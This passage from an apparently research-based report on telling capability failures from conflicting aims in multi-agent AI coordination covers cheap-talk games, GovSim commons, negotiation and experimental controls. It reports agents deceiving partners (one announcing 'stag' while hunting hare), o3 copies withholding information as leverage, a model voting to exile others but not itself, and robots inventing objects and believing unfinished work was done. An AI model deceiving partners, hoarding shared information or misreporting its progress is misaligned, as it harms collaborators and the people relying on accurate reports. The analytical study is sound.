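One-way messages worked far better than two-way messages in Battle of the Sexes, where one player had to give way, but far worse in the Stag Hunt, where each player needed reassurance about the other. An investigator can therefore try both kinds of message on agents that fail to coordinate. If one-way messages end most failures and two-way messages end few, the agents probably disagreed about which outcome to choose. If two-way messages work better, the agents probably doubted that the others would do their part.

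The 95 per cent figure also shows why success after a one-way message is weak evidence that the players had the same aims. They almost always reached the sender's favourite outcome. The receiver preferred this outcome to no match, but might have insisted on its own favourite if it could also have sent a message.

A third party can supply the message instead. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio that Crawford describes, the experimenters publicly suggested an outcome that nobody had to accept. When they suggested one of three equally good and fair outcomes, players coordinated 98 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without a suggestion. When they suggested an unfair outcome, the rate was 16 per cent. The players could understand and follow a suggestion, so they probably failed to follow the unfair one because they objected to its terms.

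### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would help in every Stag Hunt. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), he considered a version in which a player who plays safe still benefits if the other takes the risk. Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who can hunt stag or rabbits.

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
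| **Rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope also hunts rabbits. So whatever Artemis plans to do, she wants Calliope to hunt stag and has a reason to say "stag". Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from hearing it. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that Artemis will too, so a promise she can't rely on could easily leave her hunting rabbits.

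Farrell and Rabin thought this argument was strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, she does best by keeping her word, which gives her a payoff of 9 instead of 8.

The 1992 experiment could not settle the matter because the safe action in its Stag Hunt paid 800 points whatever the other player did, so nobody gained by lying. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton tested Aumann's version with two-way messages and a safe action that paid 900 points if the other player took the risk and 700 if not. When they repeated the 1992 game, players who had both announced the risky action took it 96 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 per cent in Aumann's version. Messages still raised the overall share of risky choices in Aumann's version from 19 to 42 per cent.

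Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found a much larger effect among 252 people in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one member of each pair marked on a form which action they intended to take, and then both chose. Partners changed between rounds. Charness used three Stag Hunts like Aumann's and a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Game and order of events | Senders who promised to cooperate | Players who cooperated | Pairs in which both did |
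|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt, no message** | – | 35% | 16% |
| **Stag Hunt, sender chooses, then sends message** | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| **Stag Hunt, message, then choices** | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, message, then choices** | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The last two rows come closest to demonstrating the test. Players in both games used the same kind of form, and most senders in both promised to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, where the main obstacle was doubt about what the other player would do, the promise nearly always worked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gained by defecting, senders kept 7 of their 71 promises. A general reluctance to break written promises therefore can't explain the success in the Stag Hunt.

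The order of events also mattered, although it didn't alter the payoffs. When senders chose before sending a message, their own promise could no longer influence their choice, and receivers may have seen the message as mere persuasion. Of the six groups that played in this order, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating, and two stayed mixed. By the most cautious statistical test, these results were no different from those without messages.

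It is unclear why Clark and colleagues found so much less cooperation. The payoffs are not the reason, because Charness repeated their game with one-way written messages and both players chose the risky, cooperative option in 84 per cent of pairs. The difference could come from the number of speakers, the form of the messages or the participants. An investigator who finds that communication doesn't produce cooperation in a Stag Hunt should therefore try another form of message before concluding that the agents are unwilling to cooperate.

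### When talk changes more than knowledge

Talk sometimes helps people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma too, although theory predicts that it won't. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate provided the other player does. The guilty player described earlier is an example. If a message ends defection in a game that looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' real preferences may make it a Stag Hunt.

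People also react to messages they don't need. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström studied one-way messages in eight games in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* and found that people used them both to coordinate and to deceive. The messages changed behaviour even in games that players could have solved without them, by repeatedly ruling out strategies that were never worth choosing. So a change in behaviour after a message doesn't prove that the players lacked the information in it.

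More communication does not always improve results. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2010) analyzed how level-k players would use messages in symmetric two-action games. One-way messages never made an equilibrium less likely, but they sometimes lowered the average payoff. Two-way messages raised payoffs further in some games and were harmful in others.

### Language models that can talk

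Some language models respond to messages in a Stag Hunt more strongly than people do. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a game in which each could broadcast one word before choosing. The models' cooperation rate was zero without messages and 96.7 per cent with them. In a group made up of two pairs of models from the same families, messages raised the rate from 52.2 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

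The silent groups most likely failed because of doubt, since the messages did not change the payoffs. But the models may also have treated the word "stag" as a hint about what to do, regardless of who sent it. An experimenter could check this by showing the models the same word and telling them it came from a random word generator.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round game in which four players contributed tokens to a shared pot and could pay to punish one another. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 in one version and by 4 in the other.

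| Multiplier | Contributions without and with messages | Average payoff without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **1.6** | 48% and 71% | 184.4 and 127.5 |
| **4** | 55% and 100% | 457.9 and 480.0 |

If the four players share the pot equally, a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its owner in the first version and a whole token in the second, so contributing is a sacrifice only in the first. Talk worked perfectly in the second version. In the first, messages raised contributions but lowered payoffs by almost a third, so an investigator who measured only contributions would have thought that talk had solved the problem. Larger contributions should have increased the players' total, so punishment is the likely reason for the loss. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

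Messages helped models much less in Battle of the Sexes. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the game in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with or without a message from each player before every round. Llama did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic. Pairs of GPT-4o agents went from almost complete mismatch to moderate agreement over ten rounds without messages, but improved only slightly with them.

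The payoffs were the same in all three languages, so opposed interests alone cannot explain why the effect of communication varied. The models may have argued more in some languages, or understood each other less well. The differences may also be partly due to chance, since each set-up had only ten runs and the results varied widely. Two-way messages also helped people only modestly in this game, so a small benefit for the models would have been unsurprising. A one-way version, in which only one player sends messages, would have shown whether the models could use a message when the other player could not contradict it.

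In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages generally made Llama cooperate more in English and Arabic and less in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o cooperated slightly less in all three. For models like these, a change in cooperation after communication is poor evidence of their preferences unless it also appears in other languages.

### Fewer collisions and less success

Even agents with a shared goal can do worse when they talk. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) gave two simulated robots joint household tasks, such as putting an apple on the kitchen counter. The robots started in different rooms, and each saw only part of the house. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, controlled both robots, dialogue cut "action conflict" from 94.1 to 1.5 per cent, but it also cut the share of tasks they completed from 70.6 to 52.9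 per cent.

"Conflict" here means that both robots chose the same action on the same object at the same moment, such as when both went to fetch one apple. Both robots were helpers and neither had anything to gain from the clash, so in this report's terms it is miscoordination.

The messages stopped the robots from duplicating each other's work, but many messages were unreliable. In the standard version, 66 per cent of the objects the robots mentioned were ones neither had seen. Some of these were guesses about what they would find, and others were inventions. Only 12 per cent were objects that the sender had seen and the receiver had not, which is the information a partner most needs. In one task, both robots came to believe they had finished a job they had not done.

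Sending a message used up a turn, so talking might have failed only because it left fewer turns for work. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested this by letting the robots send messages without using a turn. The robots then sent more than three times as many messages, and their success rate fell further, to 41.2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also completed fewer tasks when they could talk. The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers say they compared 80 tasks, but no whole number out of 80 gives 70.6 per cent, so the sample behind the rates may be smaller.

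An investigator who applied the simple rule to this experiment would wrongly conclude that the robots had opposed aims. Talking did not repair their failure because they could not accurately report what they had seen.

### When one agent's messages are false

One lying agent can make the test unreliable for the whole group. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four models play five rounds of a Stag Hunt that paid 10 each if all four hunted stag, and always paid 3 for hunting hare. One agent always announced "stag" but hunted hare. The other agents hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round and 43 per cent in the second.

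By the second round, an honest agent that refused to cooperate could look just like the liar. The order of events distinguishes them, because the honest agent stopped cooperating only after somebody had deceived it. Some models, including Qwen, usually kept trying to cooperate, but this was not evidence of better aims, since it helped nobody when the group could not succeed with the liar present.

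Doubt about the communication channel can do similar damage even when no agent lies. El Mir and colleagues arranged four agents in a ring, so that each saw messages from only two of the other three. All four hunted stag in just 5 per cent of rounds when the prompt described this restriction, but in every round when it did not. An agent that trusted its two neighbours needed only a 30 per cent chance that the unseen player would hunt stag to make hunting stag worthwhile, so the agents told of the restriction were probably too cautious. However, the prompt that omitted the restriction also omitted the number of players, which may account for part of the difference.

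Messages and actions can also go wrong after an agent has made its choice. Liu and colleagues had a simulator secretly reverse some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the game. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, with four agents affected, the original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time, but the reversed ones succeeded 12 per cent. Anyone who saw only the public record would have blamed the agents for refusing to cooperate.

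### When the test is valid

The test can reveal an agent's aims only if the agent can use the channel. An investigator can check this by first having the same agents play a pure coordination game, with the same kind of messages and with labels that neither side has a reason to prefer. The agents should match nearly every time, even if only one of them speaks. If they don't, their failure to benefit from talk in another game is weak evidence of conflict. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that agents can use the channel well for other tasks. The household robots, for example, could probably have agreed on a day of the week while still inventing objects.

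The investigator also has to compare what each agent says with what it then does. Suppose both purchasing agents can send a message before booking a slot. If they both say "Tuesday" and the lorry comes, they probably failed earlier only because they didn't know each other's plans. If one says "Tuesday", the other says "Wednesday", and each books the day it named, they knew that their plans clashed. Each may still have expected the other to switch, so another round of messages would help show whether they were confused or holding out.

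A broken promise is harder to interpret. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfishness is enough to explain it. But suppose two firms' agents are trying to book the same day, and neither firm cares which day it is. An agent that says "Tuesday" and then books Wednesday gains nothing for its firm, so it may be hostile or may have made a mistake. The investigator can show the agent its booking and let it try again. If the agent had misread the calendar, it should now book Tuesday, provided it can read the correction.

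## Lack of ability mistaken for conflict in language-model studies

An agent that ignores its partner can look selfish without trying to gain at the partner's expense. In Bach or Stravinsky, the level-1 player described earlier insists on its own favourite only because it assumes the other player is equally likely to choose either concert. This looks like greed, but the player loses points whenever it could have predicted that its partner would go to the other concert.

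To play well, an agent has to understand the rules, predict the other side, choose a good response and carry it out. In the table, the café's purchasing agent fails at each stage, and the bakery attributes the failures to something worse than a lack of ability.

| Stage | What the café's agent gets wrong | What the bakery may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding the rules** | It thinks the lorry comes even if the firms book different days | It doesn't care whether the bakery gets flour |
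| **Predicting the other** | It fails to notice that the bakery's agent alternates between days | It is stubborn |
| **Choosing a response** | It expects the bakery's agent to book Tuesday, but still books the café's favourite day | It is selfish |
| **Carrying out the choice** | It decides on Tuesday but clicks on Wednesday | It broke its word |

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) similarly separates what a model observes, believes and does. An agent can be good at one stage and bad at the next, so a high score on a prediction test is weak evidence that the agent will play well.

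### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, found a clear gap of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-4. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 but tested models from 2023 or earlier.

In their ten-round Battle of the Sexes, the players scored only when they chose the same option, with 10 points for the player who favoured it and 7 for the other. People often solve this game by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner half the time and scored 50 points. Taking turns would have given both players 85.

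GPT-4 lost 35 points by always insisting on its preferred option with this partner, which selfishness does not seem to explain well. A selfish player might have insisted early on in the hope that its partner would give in. In round 2, this meant losing 7 points for the chance to gain 3 in each of rounds 4, 6, 8 and 10. By round 6, only two such rounds were left, so even a partner certain to give in would have made up only 6 of the 7 points. GPT-4 was still insisting in round 10, when it had nothing left to gain. Yet it gave way in 60 per cent of rounds against a program that always chose the other option.

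The label "uncoordinated" could also mislead, because it suggests that GPT-4 could not work out what its partner would do. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it correctly predicted the alternation from round 5. When they asked it to predict the same game as an outside observer, it did so from round 3. GPT-4 therefore seems to have failed to act on a prediction it was able to make. It may not have made the prediction unless asked, or it may have made it and ignored it.

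The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 began alternating in round 5 and matched its partner in eight of ten rounds, which raised its score to 71. The new prompt gave no information about the partner and did not change the payoffs, so this is strong evidence that the earlier insistence was a mistake. Changes to the option names, their order, the story and the payoffs did not correct it.

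### One defection, never forgiven

GPT-4's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma looks similar but has a different explanation. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. It cooperated in the first round, then defected for the rest of the game.

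This time the apparent flaw helped GPT-4, which scored 90 points and would have scored 72 if it had gone back to cooperating. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. That is the best a selfish player can do, and poor prediction can't explain it because GPT-4 already knew the partner's moves.

However, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, even though defecting in the last round would have earned it 2 extra points with no risk of punishment. It was therefore not consistently selfish, and behaved more like a player following the rule "cooperate until the other side defects" than one trying to maximise its score.

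GPT-4 became forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues found that people also forgive more when a defection may have been an accident. GPT-4 may have taken the prompt as an innocent explanation for the defection, or as a hint that the experimenters wanted forgiveness. Forgiving lowered its own score, whereas learning to take turns had raised it. Its insistence in Battle of the Sexes was therefore a capability failure, while its refusal to forgive was closer to a policy.

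The published study also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. Some played the ordinary version, and others played a version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In Battle of the Sexes, people matched more often and scored significantly more with the predicting version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that version slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no difference to people's scores. People were also more likely to think it was human. Predicting first therefore improved coordination with people, who could change their minds, as well as with a fixed program.

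### Whether newer models do the same

There is little evidence on whether 2026 models take turns. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the GPT-4 result. Affonso used prompts modelled on those of Akata and colleagues and included two versions of Battle of the Sexes, but combined the results with those from other games into a single coordination score, so a model could score well without learning to take turns.

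Affonso's cooperation games provide more evidence on forgiveness. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 83.6 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 0.3 per cent after its opponent had defected. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92.8 and 4.5 per cent. Affonso calls the Gemini models grudge-holders, but these rates cover only the round after each move, so a tit-for-tat player could have similar rates. The frontier models also played each set-up only once, so their individual figures are rough.

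Some newer models plan in a way that GPT-4 did not. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, when nobody could punish it. GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round. Newer models are also good at prediction. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people at repeated rock-paper-scissors because they spotted their opponents' patterns much earlier. In that game, however, a correct prediction makes the choice of move easy, since a player who expects rock only has to choose paper.

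A model that fails to respond to its partner can also seem kind. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models stayed highly cooperative whether they kept the same partner or changed partners, although this difference affected how people played. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. Cooperation that stays high in both situations may reflect generosity or a failure to distinguish between them.

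### Greed or poor foresight in a shared lake

It can also be unclear whether a group failed through lack of ability or conflict. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version, the resource is a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

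Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without ever depleting the resource. Most of the models took more and soon emptied it. With Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, the resource always ran out in the first month, and each agent got 20 units instead of the 120 possible over a year. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53.3 per cent of runs.

Emptying the lake at once is a poor strategy for a greedy agent, even though greed is the obvious explanation. If the other four agents take 10 tons each in the first month, the fifth can take the remaining 60, half of what it would catch in a year of restraint. Taking everything makes sense for an agent that cares only about the present or expects the others to do it first. An agent that doesn't foresee what will happen to the fish might also do this.

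Piatti and colleagues favoured poor foresight as the explanation, partly because of four tests that they gave each model separately. Three tested whether the model could work out how the resource changes, what catch is sustainable if everyone takes the same amount, and what catch is sustainable when the model has to form its own belief about the others. Scores on these explained 69, 76 and 82 per cent of the differences in how long the models' groups survived. The fourth test asked each model to choose a catch without any discussion. Scores on it explained 92 per cent of the differences, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time.

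The fourth test is the most closely linked to survival, but it is the weakest evidence about the cause, because a greedy model and a short-sighted one would both fail it. The other three tests separate ability from willingness better. But the models that calculate well may also have had more training in behaving considerately, and either the skill or the training could explain why their groups survived.

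Piatti and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding a sentence telling each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's gain by 29 units. The payoffs were the same, so an agent that wanted to take all it could had no new reason to hold back.

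Besides improving foresight, however, the sentence does the arithmetic, suggests a moral rule, and gives all five agents the same number, which can serve as a focal point and reassure each of them about the others. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the sentence from its version of GovSim because the sentence gives agents reasoning that they should produce themselves. The improvement from adding the sentence makes simple greed a much less likely cause of the collapse, but doesn't show which of the other stages had failed.

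Later studies suggest that the problem is smaller in more capable models but doesn't disappear. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, re-ran the lake version three times per set-up. Large models, including the newer DeepSeek-V3, could sustain the fish with or without the added sentence, while small models failed without it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version where an agent drops out if it can't cover its needs. The lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35, yet every agent survived all twelve rounds in only 52.5 per cent of runs. Letting the agents pass binding laws raised this to 75 per cent, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction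 for multiple comparisons.

### Overreaction when nobody can gain

Greed can't explain failure in a common-interest game, such as the guessing game in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. Each player guesses a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. Players can't talk or see one another's guesses. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much.

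Suppose three players' guesses add up to 30 too many. If each player lowers its guess by 30, the total falls by 90 and ends up 60 too low, so the players need a way to divide the correction. On average, groups of people corrected about 77 per cent of the error and groups of models about 139 per cent. Starting from 30 too high, the people would end up about 7 too high and the models about 12 too low.

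In the groups of 10 to 17, 19 per cent of players kept the same guess throughout a game with exact feedback, which helped by leaving fewer people to make the correction. No model did this. People also got faster from one game to the next, while the models improved little or not at all.

Exact feedback, which gives the size of the error as well as its direction, helped people far more than it helped the models. In groups of two or three, people needed 4.3 rounds with exact feedback and 9.3 with only the direction. Llama 3.3 did worse with exact feedback, needing 11.3 rounds instead of 9.0. With only the direction, however, small groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step needed 6.7 rounds, fewer than people did.

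The models had no motive to undo each other's work, though someone who saw only the guesses might think they were doing so on purpose. Each may have failed to predict that the others would also correct the error, or may have had a habit of changing its guess whenever the result was wrong. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to keep its guess more often, so training can at least partly change the habit.

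### Knowing what the other side wants

The gap between predicting and choosing also appears when models much newer than GPT-4 bargain. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty, and each side had private priorities. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

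Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities did worse, although the information should have helped them. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty can offer it in return for a higher price. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, the seller's average result in completed deals fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

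In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But when they conceded something the other side wanted, they seldom got anything valuable in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

The researchers then made both sides write down what they would give and what they would ask for before each offer. Deals became no more efficient, and among fully informed pairs the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Failing to agree left each side no better off than the worst contract it could have signed. An observer might mistake the extra failures for tougher bargaining when both sides were just following a template badly. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the increase may also be due to chance.

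Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models lack the skill to turn knowledge into strategy, but their results leave some room for another explanation. The same model played both roles, and it tended to withhold what it thought the seller wanted when it was the buyer, but to oblige the buyer when it was the seller. It may have learned from human text that good salespeople please their customers, in which case some of what looks like poor bargaining is a preference. Giving the two roles neutral names would help show how much of it is.

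### Decisions that agents fail to carry out

An agent can also settle on the right action and then not finish it. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents had left outdated or contradictory reports. For example, an agent might have reported that a new version of a website is working when a screenshot shows that it is failing. The model has to find out the truth, repair the system and then close the task properly, for instance by releasing a lock that keeps other agents out of a file.

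GPT-6 Astra did best, passing two thirds of the individual checks, but it completed only 28.7 per cent of the tasks. Each model failed between 58 and 72 per cent of its closing actions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 often failed these because they did not release a lock or hand the work over. GPT-6 Astra usually stopped early, as if the job were done, and rarely ran out of steps.

When the model left the file locked in these tasks, it may have forgotten the last step, or may never have understood that releasing the lock was part of the job. It gained nothing by keeping the lock, and the other agents existed only as recorded messages, so it had no live rival to obstruct. To an agent waiting for the file, however, the same failure looks like hoarding or obstruction.

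Models also passed only 11.0 per cent of tasks that required them to repair a problem, compared with 28.1 per cent of tasks that only required investigation. A comparison set showed almost no difference. Lai and colleagues take this as evidence that resolving a contradiction is harder than spotting it. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.052), but it fits the pattern in GPT-4 and the car sellers.

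Sometimes the failure is in the experiment's software. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the study, in which a length limit had cut some models off before they answered. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the program recorded each empty answer as a defection. These empty answers made up 78 per cent of the recorded moves of one model, Kimi K2. Cooperation across all the models had seemed to fall to 76 per cent, but it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent when the researchers counted only real answers.

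When Kimi K2 gave empty answers, the program running the game filled in a move, which made the model appear to behave differently in each game. In a bluffing game, the program entered a claim that was never a bluff, so the model looked honest. In an auction, it entered the theoretically ideal bid, so the model looked perfectly rational. An investigator should therefore read the raw answers before drawing conclusions about motives.

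### Unwillingness excused as incompetence

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute an agent's deliberate choice to a lack of skill. The copies of o3 that withheld information from their team could have seemed like bad communicators if nobody had read their plans to use that information as leverage.

Rehm's study contains a clearer case. In one version, the lake eventually shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents. The agents could vote to exile a member, and the whole group was likely to starve without such a law or some other reserve. They nearly always starved, but this seems not to have been another failure of foresight, because the agents had thought of exile. Across all the versions, laws that named a member to exile were the second most common kind of proposal, but only 1.6 per cent of them passed.

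Some of the votes were plainly self-interested. Agents often wrote a general rule for removing agents and learned which agent it would remove only from a preview. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 per cent of the time when it named Qwen itself, so it evidently understood what the rule would do.

Both poor planning and reluctance to exile a colleague, which is not the same as hostility, seem to have contributed to the starvation. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, every exile law passed, but the share of runs without starvation rose only from 2.5 to 15 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the agents more time to reason raised the share to 27.5 per cent.

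*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats the overuse of a shared energy supply as a self-defeating coordination failure, but notes that stronger reasoning has not reliably made models cooperate in related experiments. In one such experiment from 2025, described in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, models built for reasoning were more likely than others to free-ride and to avoid paying to punish free-riders. A lack of reasoning ability is a poor explanation for their behavior, though they were not especially shrewd, since they also lowered their own payoffs.

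As with the misread calendar, it helps to check who benefits from an agent's errors. Suppose the café's agent has to release the mill's booking calendar after using it. If it fails to do so equally often no matter who is waiting, it is probably unreliable. If it releases the calendar promptly whenever the café needs another slot and fails only when the bakery is next, it is clearly able to release it. It may still need a reminder that someone else is waiting, but continuing to hold the calendar after a clear reminder is much harder to excuse.

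## Experimental controls that separate the causes

Reminding an agent that someone is waiting for the calendar is a small experiment that removes one possible cause, forgetfulness, without changing the agent's interests. Cross-play, role swaps, pre-play messages and requests for predictions work in a similar way, as do the controls below.

If removing a suspected cause stops the failure, that cause helped produce it, but perhaps not alone. In the earlier dispute where mild spite and slight optimism led to war only in combination, removing either would have prevented the war. If the failure continues after a suspected cause is removed, something else is enough to produce it.

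### Checking that the agent understands

The simplest control is a comprehension check. In a two-player game with two actions each, the investigator can ask the agent to state all eight payoffs and to say what it should do if its partner books Wednesday. If the agent answers incorrectly, its choices are poor evidence of its preferences.

Correct answers are weaker evidence, because an agent may know something when asked but not use it when it acts, as happened with GPT-4's predictions. The questions may also improve its play by drawing attention to the payoffs, so the investigator can question half the agents before the game and half afterwards. If those questioned beforehand play better, the agents can understand the game but don't think it through unprompted.

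### A twin without the conflict of interest

To test whether opposed interests caused a failure, an investigator can build a common-interest version of the task. The actions, wording and messages stay the same, but both agents receive the average of their two original payoffs for each outcome. The table shows this version of each of the five basic games.

| Game | What each player gets in the twin | Can sensible players still fail? |
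|---|---|---|
| **Pure coordination** | 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch | Yes, as before |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 2.5 for a match, 0 for a mismatch | Yes, because they still have to pick the same concert |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1 if both hunt stag, −0.6 if one does, 0 if neither does | Yes, if they doubt each other |
| **Chicken** | 0 if both go straight, otherwise 1 | Hardly ever, because swerving costs nothing |
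| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one does, 0 if neither does | No, because cooperating is always better |

If two agents keep failing in the twin of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the investigator should suspect a lack of ability, because selfishness is not the reason. Repeated failure in the twin of the Stag Hunt could just as well come from doubt about the partner. Hunting stag is also less risky in this twin, where a hunter needs only 27 per cent confidence in its partner, compared with about 55 per cent in the original game. Some improvement would therefore be likely even if neither agent had been selfish.

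The twin can't separate greed from mild spite. Both players receive the same amount x, so if a spiteful agent subtracts α times its partner's payoff from its own, the outcome is worth (1 − α)x to it. When α is less than 1, the agent therefore wants x to be as large as possible, just as a greedy agent does.

### A scripted partner and its secrets

When two models fail together, each responds to the other, so it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. An investigator can replace one of them with a program that follows known rules. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which a language model haggles over a price with such a program. The program has a secret limit price, a secret degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but cannot change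 its prices or decisions.

Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of them, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so the right move was to walk away. Twelve of the models never made a deal in these cases. Counting every missing deal as a breakdown would have penalised these models for correctly walking away. Where a deal was possible, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reached one 52 per cent of the time, while each of the others reached one at least 95 per cent of the time.

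Because the partner was scripted, Zhang and colleagues could also change its tone without changing how it set prices. All 13 models got worse prices when the partner's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when they gave none, losing about 1 to 6 per cent of the total gain available. A live partner would probably have changed its offers along with its tone, and the experiment could not have separated the two effects.

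The researchers then revealed the hidden facts in stages. In one condition, the model received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have assigned to the partner's secrets. In another, it learned the secrets themselves. A near-optimal program provided a reference score, so the gap between that score and the model's unaided score splits into three parts:

reference − unaided = (given probabilities − unaided) + (told secrets − given probabilities) + (reference − told secrets)

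These parts measure how much the model lost through poor inference, uncertainty that inference could not remove, and poor use of facts it had. Each row adds up to 100 per cent, so some figures below can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Poor use of known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 18% | 53% | 29% |
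| **Grok 4.20** | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini did almost as badly even with full information about its partner, so its poor results were a capability failure. When given the secret information, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference program, which had to infer that information. This is why one of Claude's figures is above 100 per cent and another is negative.

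Using a scripted partner as a control can hide failures that arise only when both sides adapt, such as when two agents keep swapping names and failing to coordinate. An agent may also treat a program differently from a live partner, just as people shared less with AI agents than with humans.

### Automating part of the job

Yadav and colleagues used automation to separate inability from unwillingness in their teams of ten copies of one model. Each run had 20 rounds and 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Every agent started with its own set of pieces and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue.

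The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy completed 204, which served as the ceiling.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requested every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows output as a share of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

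| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
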